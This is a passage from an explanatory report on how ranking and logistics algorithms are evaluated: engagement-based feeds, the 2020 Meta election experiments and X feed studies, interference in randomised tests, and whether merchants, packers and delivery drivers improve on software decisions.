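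In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" quotes and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. That is surely true of some fixes, but his examples concern vaccines and well-being, and he does not respond in detail to criticism of the 2018 change. A few weeks earlier, Facebook had said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that the downsides of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

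### Changing what the ranking rewards

One remedy is to ask users what they value. Facebook can't ask about every post, but it can survey some users and train a model to predict how others would answer. Suppose this model estimates a 60% chance that the user would call the puppy photo worth their time, and a 30% chance for the parking complaint. If this prediction has a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.30 to A's score and 0.15 to B's. Even with a comment worth ten likes, A now scores higher than B, 0.45 to 0.39.

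*Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* (Benton, 2021) reports Facebook's April 2021 announcement that it would make more use of direct feedback. Facebook's ranking already combined surveys with interactions in 2016, according to Engadget's *Facebook tweaks your News Feed to show more relevant stories*, yet Facebook introduced the MSI weights two years later. Survey data is therefore not enough if other terms in the score outweigh it, or if managers reject changes that reduce engagement.

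Some evidence suggests that a feed based on users' stated preferences would differ from one based on engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content and hostility towards the other side, but it might also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they share. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks and viewing time, and because people answer for themselves, they may approve of a false story that harms others.

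Platforms can also give users more control. On Facebook, people can choose "Show more" or "Show less" for a post, which temporarily changes the scores of that post and others like it. They can also open a separate feed that shows the newest posts first. Narayanan doesn't think a purely chronological feed is realistic for a mainstream platform, because there is too much to read. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking posts by algorithm, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Accounts with many followers also keep their advantage in a chronological feed.

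Jordan wants to change how creators earn money. On a typical streaming service, musicians upload songs, listeners hear them, and the platform earns money from advertising or subscriptions. A recommender may match songs to listeners well, but the platform has little incentive to pass much of that money to the musicians. Jordan also sees a strong incentive for the platform to replace musicians with generative AI.

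Jordan's alternative is a three-sided market of musicians, listeners and brands. One recommender system connects musicians with listeners, and others help brands find songs that suit their image and the audience they want to reach. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid at that moment. The platform measures how the audience responds, and other brands that want to reach similar people can see the results and approach the musician. A musician with a small but loyal audience could therefore earn money from brands even if streaming brings in little. United Masters, where Jordan sits on the board, is built on this design.

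The feedback loop would remain in this market, because musicians would have a reason to write what brands want to buy. A song that works in a bank's advert may not be the one that listeners value most. The design also needs a third party that will pay for something useful, which is easier to find for music than for politics. The Polish party wanted attention and votes, so the chance to license its posts to a brand would have given it little reason to attack its opponents less.

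## How can a system be tested while millions of people use it?

Records from an old ranking can't show how people will respond to a new one, so a platform eventually has to try the new one on real users. It usually gives the new version to a random group and compares them with everyone else. This works well for a change that affects each user separately, such as a larger font, but the result can be badly wrong when users affect each other, as they do on a social network or when they compete for the same couriers.

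### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. *Capability* evaluation examines the AI system and its technical components, including its outputs and training data. *Human interaction* evaluation examines how the system affects its users, including whether it works for them and whether they rely on it too much. *Systemic impact* evaluation examines the wider systems around it, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

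Misinformation can be tested at three levels. A capability test might count how often a model makes false statements. A study of human interaction would measure whether readers believe them, which may depend on how clearly the app labels text written by AI. A study of systemic impact might measure whether people's trust in the news changes, which also depends on whether they can turn to fact-checkers and other authorities. A model that does well on the first test could still do badly on the second because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

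Capability tests are by far the most common. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023 and found few at the other two levels. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which most safety tests score single responses to prompts written by researchers, and tests with longer conversations usually involve someone trying to make the model misbehave. Studies of ordinary use are still few but growing in number, and some draw on logs of real conversations. The trials with British chatbot users and Kenyan clinicians belong to this second level.

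Systemic impact is the hardest to evaluate because some effects appear only when very many people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as early indicators. Social media feeds are a useful comparison because they already have billions of users and researchers have run large experiments on them.

### Why a randomised test can mislead

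In a randomised test, participants are chosen at random to get the new version. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in age, habits and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the new version or from luck. But this assumes that one participant's result doesn't depend on which version the others get. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*.

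Suppose a delivery company receives 120 orders in an evening and its couriers can serve 100 of them. An engineer proposes a rule that gives an order priority, and the company tests the rule on a random half of the orders. The couriers serve all 60 priority orders, which leaves them time for only 40 of the other 60. Priority orders are therefore 50% more likely to be served, and the engineer recommends the rule for every order. But if every order has priority, none has an advantage, and the couriers still serve 100 of 120.

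The company needs to know the difference between using the rule for everyone and using it for no one:

100/120 − 100/120 = 0

The test measures the difference between two groups that share the same couriers:

60/60 − 40/60 = 1/3

A smaller test wouldn't solve the problem. If only 12 orders get priority, the couriers serve all 12 and have time for 88 of the other 108, or about 81%. The priority orders still seem to do 23% better, and running the test on more evenings would only make the company more confident in that wrong figure.

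### Ways around interference, and what they cost

One remedy is to randomise whole regions, such as cities. Couriers in one city rarely deliver in another, so the company can give priority to every order in some randomly chosen cities and to none in the others. If all the cities are like the one in the example, couriers in each city deliver 100 of its 120 orders with or without priority, and the test correctly shows no gain.

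Comparing cities makes the estimate less precise, because the company has only a few dozen cities instead of millions of orders. Suppose the share of orders served typically differs between cities by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), and each group has 20 cities. The margin of error is then about 3 points in either direction, however many orders each city handles. A test that assigned two million orders individually would have a margin of about 0.1 points, but its estimate would be biased. The company can narrow the margin by pairing similar cities or comparing each one with its own past, but it may still miss a small improvement.

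Testing by region also works less well for a social network, because people have friends in other cities. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that researchers can avoid interference only by putting a participant's friends and family in the same group as the participant. They know of no randomised experiment on social media that has done this.

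A company that operates in a single city can alternate time periods instead. It might switch the whole city between the old and new rules every two hours, in random order, so that orders placed at the same time always follow the same rule. But one period affects the next. If one rule leaves couriers stranded in the suburbs when its period ends, the rule that follows will look worse than it is. Analysts can discard the first half hour of each period, but they then lose a quarter of the data. The method also cannot measure slow effects. Couriers may take weeks to learn which orders are worth accepting, and political views change too slowly to be compared across two-hour periods.

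To measure slow effects, a platform can use a long-term holdout, keeping a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. This can reveal, for example, that a new notification makes users open an app more often in the first week but less often by the sixth month. Engineers have to maintain two versions, and the holdout group misses any improvements. If the old version turns out to be harmful, the group is also exposed to it for longer. Some users will leave during the test, and if more leave one group than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

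Interference also affects holdout tests. If 1% of users keep the old feed, most creators still write for the other 99%. If the new ranking encourages angrier posts, the holdout group will see them too, so comparing the groups will miss part of the effect.

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest published experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with 17 outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

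Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Participants also spent much less time on both platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

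The researchers found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one). According to Cunningham (2023), a detailed critique of the experiments, the experiments could detect an effect on polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. An effect that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile, so "no significant effect" here means that any effect on the individual was very small at most.

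Two companion experiments over the same three months had similar results. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), one studied about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group. Cunningham reports that this lowered participants' news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations but did not reduce their polarization. The other experiment cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

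In a fourth experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, researchers paid some of them to leave the platforms altogether for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to shift votes away from Donald Trump by 2.6 percentage points, which could decide a close election. But the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes at once. An experiment with tens of thousands of people can therefore be too small to confirm an effect that would matter nationally.

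### The ranking changed during the study

Another problem with the comparison between the two feeds was that the control group, which was supposed to have the usual algorithm, had an unusually cautious one for part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some of them designed to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

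Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlaps with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such posts, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Without the 24% fall, it would have had about 78. On this rough calculation, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but 22% less rather than 41%.

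The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods do not match exactly. The emergency changes may also have affected the chronological group, whose friends were still using the algorithm. A surge of false claims about the election could also have hidden part of the fall. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking might give different results, but their readers couldn't know that the ranking had changed halfway through.

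Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, recalled that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers did not discuss them widely, according to Courthouse News. The public still does not know the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes.

### Experiments without the platform's help

Other researchers have found ways to study a feed without the company's cooperation. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the Twitter study described in the previous section, surveyed users about individual tweets and compared those the platform's ranking chose with those a chronological timeline would have shown. This is a good way to find out what a ranking selects and how people react to it, but it can't show whether people's attitudes would change after weeks with a different feed, because the researchers didn't change anyone's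 feed.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered posts on X inside the user's web browser as the page loaded. For ten days, 1,256 participants saw posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes either higher or lower in their feeds than usual. The researchers didn't remove any posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

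Northeastern University reports that people who saw less of this content ended up about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up about 2 points cooler. According to figures Cunningham cites, affective polarization in the United States grew by about 25 points between 1978 and 2020, so 2 points corresponds to roughly three years of growth. It is unknown whether the effect would last or keep growing after ten days.

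*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested X's own ranking through a setting that let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

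Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, opinions shifted to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching had no significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization.

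Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the range of chance. A small sample can't explain this, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer by news organisations (11% of posts, compared with 27%). Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who follows an activist because of the algorithm keeps seeing that activist's posts after turning the algorithm off.

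The result has some weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned the feed people used during the study, but participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had actively chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a degree, for example. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they can't rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control. Most of the evidence that participants kept to their assigned feed is also self-reported.

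### Why the results differ

The results of the 2020 Facebook study and the *Nature* study conflict less than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had probably used it for years, and found no change in their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change when they took it away. Their new finding concerns people who got the algorithm after doing without it, a group the Facebook study did not examine.

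A system shows *hysteresis* when removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who stop using a language app for a week after years of use. They will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. The same problem affects any experiment that takes something away, including the one that paid people to leave Facebook. Opinions about a sitting president form over several years, and six weeks off Facebook may be too short to reverse them.

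The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Feelings about parties are stable, and both studies found the algorithm left them unchanged. Opinions about a current war or a court case may move more easily. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* quotes Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the 2020 study, as saying that political attitudes are "very sticky". But Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party in only ten days. On Cunningham's figures, that 2-point change is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, about three times the smallest effect the 2020 experiments could reliably detect.

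The most likely explanation is that they changed exactly the content that makes people dislike the other side. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. Politics also made up only about 14% of what the control group saw on Facebook, compared with about half of all posts in the X study, although the researchers classified posts differently.

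The platforms have also changed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% in those years, while reactions to other pages rose. In 2025 Facebook relaxed its restrictions, and reactions to news increased again. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments, because the platforms they tested no longer exist in that form. The X results have the same limitation, since they describe one company's ranking in the summer of 2023.

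### One person's feed and everyone's

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while hundreds of millions kept theirs, so the results leave out at least two ways a ranking can affect a society.

Interference also occurs when people share content with each other. Suppose a new ranking makes a user's feed 2% less hostile directly, and up to a further 6% less hostile through their friends, who see fewer hostile posts and so share fewer. The effect through friends is proportional to the fraction of them who have the new ranking. If a random half of all users get it, their feeds become 5% less hostile (2 + 3), and everyone else's become 3% less hostile. The test shows a difference of 2%, but giving everyone the new ranking would reduce hostility by 8%. Interference hides most of the benefit here, whereas in the courier example it made a useless rule look good.

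Creators also adapt to a ranking, as the Polish party said it had, but they won't adapt to a change that affects only a few thousand of their followers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil tweets received. An experiment that changes only some readers' feeds leaves creators' behavior almost unchanged, so it misses what may be the main way a ranking changes politics.

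The total can also change suddenly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a feed experiment to a test that raises the demand for electricity at a few substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If the test includes enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control group's part of it. The two groups look the same in both cases, but it would be wrong to conclude that demand has no effect on blackouts.

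A null result doesn't always hide a large harm, though. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments measured, because the experiments changed so little for so short a time. An undetected effect of 0.03 standard deviations could then correspond to 0.3 or 0.6 in the whole population, a quarter to a half of the rise in polarization since 1978. He still doubts that social media caused most of that rise. The rise began some 20 years before social media existed, other countries with the same platforms don't show it consistently, and between 1996 and 2012 it was fastest in the groups that used the internet least.

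Small effects on individuals don't always add up to a large effect overall. X lets volunteers attach corrections, called community notes, to misleading posts, and people share a post much less once it has a note. Researchers added this reduction to a model of how false claims spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election. The model predicted that notes would make little difference overall, because popular accounts spread a claim widely before any note appears. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that later observations of the platform matched this prediction.

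In general, they recommend using experiments to measure how individuals respond, a model to work out what happens when everyone responds at once, and observation to check the model. Each method has its own weaknesses. For example, observational studies often compare places that got fast internet early with places that got it late. Such studies have found links between social media and hate crime or falling trust in institutions, but early internet access may have affected those places in other ways too. If methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, one of those weaknesses is less likely to have produced it.

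### Who gets to run the test

A platform can run any of these tests on its own users, but outsiders usually need its permission. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that platforms rarely agree to collaborate.

Collaboration gives researchers samples and data that they couldn't get otherwise, but the company keeps some control. Wagner, who observed the 2020 project from the inside, judged the studies to be rigorous and carefully checked. Iyer reports that he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta said that it had no power to suppress their findings, but it was able to change the ranking while they were measuring it. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could do this to look better, though they don't claim that Meta did.

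Independent researchers avoid that conflict of interest but have less access and control. Gauthier and colleagues could directly observe the feeds of only a few hundred people who installed a browser extension on a desktop computer, and their sample was too small to compare many kinds of user. Browser extensions can reorder what one person sees, but they can't change the ranking for a whole region or for all of someone's friends, so only the platform can run the tests that deal with interference. Independent researchers also can't prevent unannounced changes, and X could have altered its algorithm during the seven weeks without their knowledge.

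Access to data has worsened in some respects. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less transparent over the previous two years, and that Meta had not updated the dataset they used since 2022. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, and American legislators have proposed a similar law. Bagchi and colleagues think such laws could make independent audits possible if governments enforce them properly.

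Data alone wouldn't let an outsider assign users to a different feed, but it would be enough for a simpler reform, in which platforms publish a dated list of major changes to their rankings. Scientists who run experiments like these register their plans in advance so that others can see whether the plans changed later. Platforms have no such practice for ranking changes. If Meta had published a dated list of its 63 changes in 2020, anyone reading the chronological feed study could have seen that its control group didn't have one fixed algorithm.

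## When do workers improve on a logistics algorithm's decisions?

The results of logistics decisions are quicker and easier to measure than the political effects of a feed. A company can see within months whether a part sold, and within minutes how long a parcel took to pack. Its workers can often override the software, and researchers have used these overrides to test whether the people or the software make better decisions.

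### From the forecast to the doorstep

To deliver brake pads to customers, a large retailer has to forecast how many sets people will buy, order them from a supplier and choose where to store them. After a customer pays, somebody picks the pads from a shelf and packs them, the company plans a route for the van, and a driver delivers the parcel. Software can propose what to do at each step, and each decision limits the next. If the forecast is too low, for example, the retailer will order too few pads, and a better delivery route can't make up the shortage.

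People can intervene almost anywhere in this chain. A merchant, who manages a range of products, can change the forecast or keep a part in a shop that the software recommends removing. A store manager can delay an order, a packer can use a bigger box, and a driver can change the sequence of stops. A merchant may have days to think about a product while a packer has seconds, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

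### Two experiments with merchants

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software recommended removing certain parts from certain shops, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the shops and the merchants in the other 85%. The study compared the same part across shops, so differences between popular and unpopular parts could not explain the result.

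The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that the software had a long sales record for old parts but little data on new ones, whereas a merchant might know that a popular car is about to reach the age at which its brakes wear out.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report that merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Here the merchants adjusted a forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to calculate stock levels.

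The results may conflict because the merchants overrode the software in different ways. In the first experiment, they replaced its final decision, while in the second they contributed information and left the calculation to the software. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly. The first also covered only parts the software had already selected for removal, so its merchants may have had less chance to be right.

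In both experiments, merchants helped with growing products. In the second, the average squared forecast error for these products was 5.98 with automation and 2.35 with the merchants' changes. For established products it was about 2.25 either way. But growing products made up only 3% of the range, so they can't account for the whole gain in profit.

About two-thirds of the gain came from the top tenth of products, ranked by the previous year's gross margin. Merchants may have paid more attention to these products, and mistakes on them are also more expensive. Being one unit short costs more when the part earns $200 than when it earns $2, but an ordinary accuracy score counts both errors equally. A company that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy could therefore miss some of their value.

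### How much does a merchant need to know?

Knowing something the software doesn't is not enough to make an override useful. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show why by separating a forecast's error into parts. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the actual demand, and let *η* be the amount the merchant adds to the forecast. The variance of the new error, which measures how widely the errors spread, is

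var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The covariance, cov(*ε*, *η*), is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But every adjustment also adds some variance of its own. The merchant therefore reduces the variance only if

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*)

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, and the merchant's adjustments have one of 8. If the correlation between them is −0.3, the merchant moves the forecast in the right direction more often than not. Yet the variance of the errors rises from 100 to 116 (100 + 64 − 48), so the forecasts get worse. The merchant has useful information but overreacts to it, and halving every adjustment would reduce the variance to 92. If the correlation were −0.6, the full adjustments would reduce it to 68.

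At the spare-parts chain, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,065. Adding twice the covariance to the first figure gives a net reduction of about 1,768, so what the merchants knew outweighed the noise they added. Little of the improvement came from correcting a constant tendency to forecast too high or too low, which software can do from past records without any private information.

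The formula suggests that people should intervene only in unusual cases. When a road closure is about to cut a shop off from its customers, a merchant who knows about it can correct a large error. In an ordinary week there is little to correct, and most changes will be noise. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) also treat uncertainty as critical, along with how far ahead the forecast extends.

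The research at the large retailer also found that discretion could do harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, a merchant might raise a forecast because a supplier wants a bigger order, which has nothing to do with what customers will buy.

Overriding the algorithm out of habit can be just as unhelpful. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that orders stock for shops, found that managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended placing them, and rushed to order when it didn't. Knowing about a local festival would be a good reason to order early that week, but a manager who delays orders week after week probably isn't acting on knowledge about each order.

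### Packers who reach for a bigger box

Warehouse packers sometimes depart from an algorithm's instructions because they know better, and sometimes because the instructions are hard to follow. At the Chinese company Alibaba, workers receive instructions from software on which items to put in which box, and in what order. The software is designed to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

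Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the worker has a better solution because they have information the algorithm lacks. They might see that a coat won't fold as small as its listed measurements suggest. A *complexity deviation* happens when the worker can't carry out the instructions exactly or doesn't want to. The items might fit only in one awkward arrangement that takes several minutes to find.

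A box that is full in theory may be impractical for a person to pack, and a worwho tries it and then switches to another box does part of the job twice. A test of the algorithm alone could show that every package fits its box without detecting this problem.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For those packages, a redesigned algorithm changed its instructions in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the packages the model flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

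The redesign solved only part of the problem, since workers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of these packages. The time saving applies only to the selected packages, so it would be smaller across the whole warehouse. Bigger boxes also use more cardboard and take up more room in a van. A full account would weigh these drawbacks against the time saved and consider how a faster pace affects the packers.

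### Why drivers leave the fastest route

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition using 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, according to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). Competitors had to predict the order in which experienced drivers visited their stops. Amazon already had software that could find short routes, but drivers often departed from its plans.

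Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the winning entry in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They first calculated the fastest possible order of stops for 1,107 routes that drivers had taken and Amazon had rated as high quality. The fastest orders had an average travel time of about 181 minutes. The drivers' routes averaged 204 minutes, which was 12.9% longer.

Drivers know which roads are hard to use in heavy traffic, where they can park and which stops are easy to serve together, as MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* explains. If four customers live around a courtyard with one good parking space outside, a driver might park there and deliver all four parcels on foot, even if the software's map suggests a faster order by road. The 12.9% figure compares only estimated travel times between stops, so it doesn't count minutes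 saved this way.

Customers' hours may be another reason. *Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* lists recipients' availability among the reasons couriers change their plans. But official delivery windows explain little of the pattern in Amazon's data. Across about 163,000 stops, the drivers' routes missed 647 windows. Cook and colleagues' routes missed around 690 even when their program ignored the windows, because few stops had a restrictive one. A driver may still know that a certain shop closes for lunch, but the data don't record such knowledge.

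Drivers usually finished one delivery zone before starting the next. When Cook and colleagues required their program to do the same, its fastest routes became 3.5% longer but much more like the drivers' routes. This accounts for only about a quarter of the drivers' extra travel time. The order of the zones also mattered, because the program might cover the right zones from north-east to south-west when the driver had gone the other way.

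The zone pattern could come from the drivers' knowledge, from Amazon's routing software, or from the way warehouse staff sorted and loaded the parcels. Amazon never released the routes its software had proposed, so Cook and colleagues can't tell how much their program reproduces the drivers' choices and how much it reproduces Amazon's planning.

A worked example in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) has the same ambiguity, because the paper describes one route both as Amazon's plan and as the route the driver took. That route takes 177 minutes, while the fastest takes 172. The paper also finds a compromise that resembles the longer route but takes 174.5 minutes, so a planner may be able to keep much of a familiar route without all of the extra travel time.

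### Forbid, limit or learn

A company that forbids overrides removes the noise and habit in workers' changes, but also loses any private information behind them. At the car-parts retailer, a ban would have improved decisions on mature and declining products but worsened those on growing products. A ban also leaves nobody to stop an absurd decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that unsupervised pricing algorithms once priced a textbook at $23 million, and another time priced thousands of products at £0.01. The second mistake cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A company could ban routine changes but still require a person to approve prices or orders outside a plausible range.

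Limiting overrides is more promising when a company can tell in advance where people help. Merchants at the spare-parts chain significantly increased profits on the top three tenths of products by gross margin, and reduced them on three of the lower tenths. If they had adjusted only the top three, the estimated gain would have been about 7% larger than when they could adjust everything, and they would have had fewer than a third as many products to review. This estimate was made after the results were known, so the chain would need a new experiment to confirm it.

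A company can also limit the size of changes, as in the example of the merchant who did better by halving every adjustment. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments. But a strict cap would prevent the large correction a merchant needs to make when a road closes. The company could instead allow small changes freely and require a written reason for large ones, which would also give it a record of what its software is missing.

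Learning from overrides goes further, because the software itself changes. Alibaba's redesign did this for packing, and the Amazon data have allowed researchers to try it for routes. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, start with the distances between zones and subtract a reward when two zones belong to the same block:

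cost of the next move = distance − reward for staying in the block

For example, a driver might be 3 km from a zone in another block and 4 km from one in the same block. If staying in the block earns a reward equivalent to 2 km, the program treats the second zone as only 2 km away and chooses it. The researchers look for rewards that bring the total adjusted distance of the drivers' actual routes as close as possible to the minimum. They then refine the adjusted distances between particular zones.

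The competition's score measures how much a predicted route differs from the driver's, with zero for a perfect match. Holani and colleagues reduced it from 0.0633, using distance alone, to 0.0533. Without the block rules, their best score was 0.0571. The rules also reduced how often the program crossed between the larger blocks, from at least 24% more often than drivers did to within 4% of the drivers' number.

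Cook and colleagues' winning program scored 0.0248 in 2021, so the newer method is less accurate. But a manager can read the newer method's rules and ask whether they make sense. That matters because a good score shows only that the program resembles the drivers, who may have bad habits as well as useful knowledge.

A company should find out why workers depart from the software's instructions before training the software to copy them. If packers know that coats take up more space than their listed measurements suggest, the company can correct the measurements. If packers choose large boxes because the instructions are too complicated, it can simplify the instructions. If a store manager orders late out of habit, copying the delay would make it permanent. Also, once workers follow the retrained software's instructions, the company can no longer observe what they would have done otherwise.

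### Sensible orders, unstable supply

When firms' orders depend on each other, the orders can become unstable even if each firm makes a reasonable decision. This is the bullwhip effect: small changes in what customers buy cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain.

Suppose a retailer buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Customers buy 100 boxes a week, and each firm keeps one week's demand in stock. Each uses the latest week's orders as its forecast, and goods arrive within the week. Then customer demand rises to 110 boxes a week and stays there.

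The retailer orders 110 boxes to replace what it sold and another 10 to raise its stock to the new level. The wholesaler sees demand of 120, so it orders 120 to replace what it shipped and 20 to increase its own stock, for a total of 140. The factory sees an increase of 40, so it makes 140 boxes to ship and another 40 to keep in stock.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
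|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory increase production by 80%, then cut it to well below the original level. Every firm counted correctly and followed the same reasonable rule, so an evaluator who tested each firm's ordering software separately might approve all three programs.

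Sharing the retailer's sales figures would help. If all three firms based their stock targets on the 110 boxes that customers bought, the wholesaler would order 130 in the first week and the factory would make 140. From the second week, both figures would be 110. Some increase is unavoidable because each firm wants ten more boxes in stock, but production would no longer collapse afterwards.

An override can make the swings larger or smaller. If a wholesaler's buyer sees orders jump to 120, expects further growth and adds 20 boxes to the order, the factory would make 220 in the first week instead of 180. A buyer who calls the retailer and learns that customers are buying only 110 could prevent much of the swing. Measuring either override only by the wholesaler's profit would leave out its effect on the factory. The experiments with merchants have a similar limit because they measured the retailers'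 profits but not their suppliers'.

### How much is automated in 2026?

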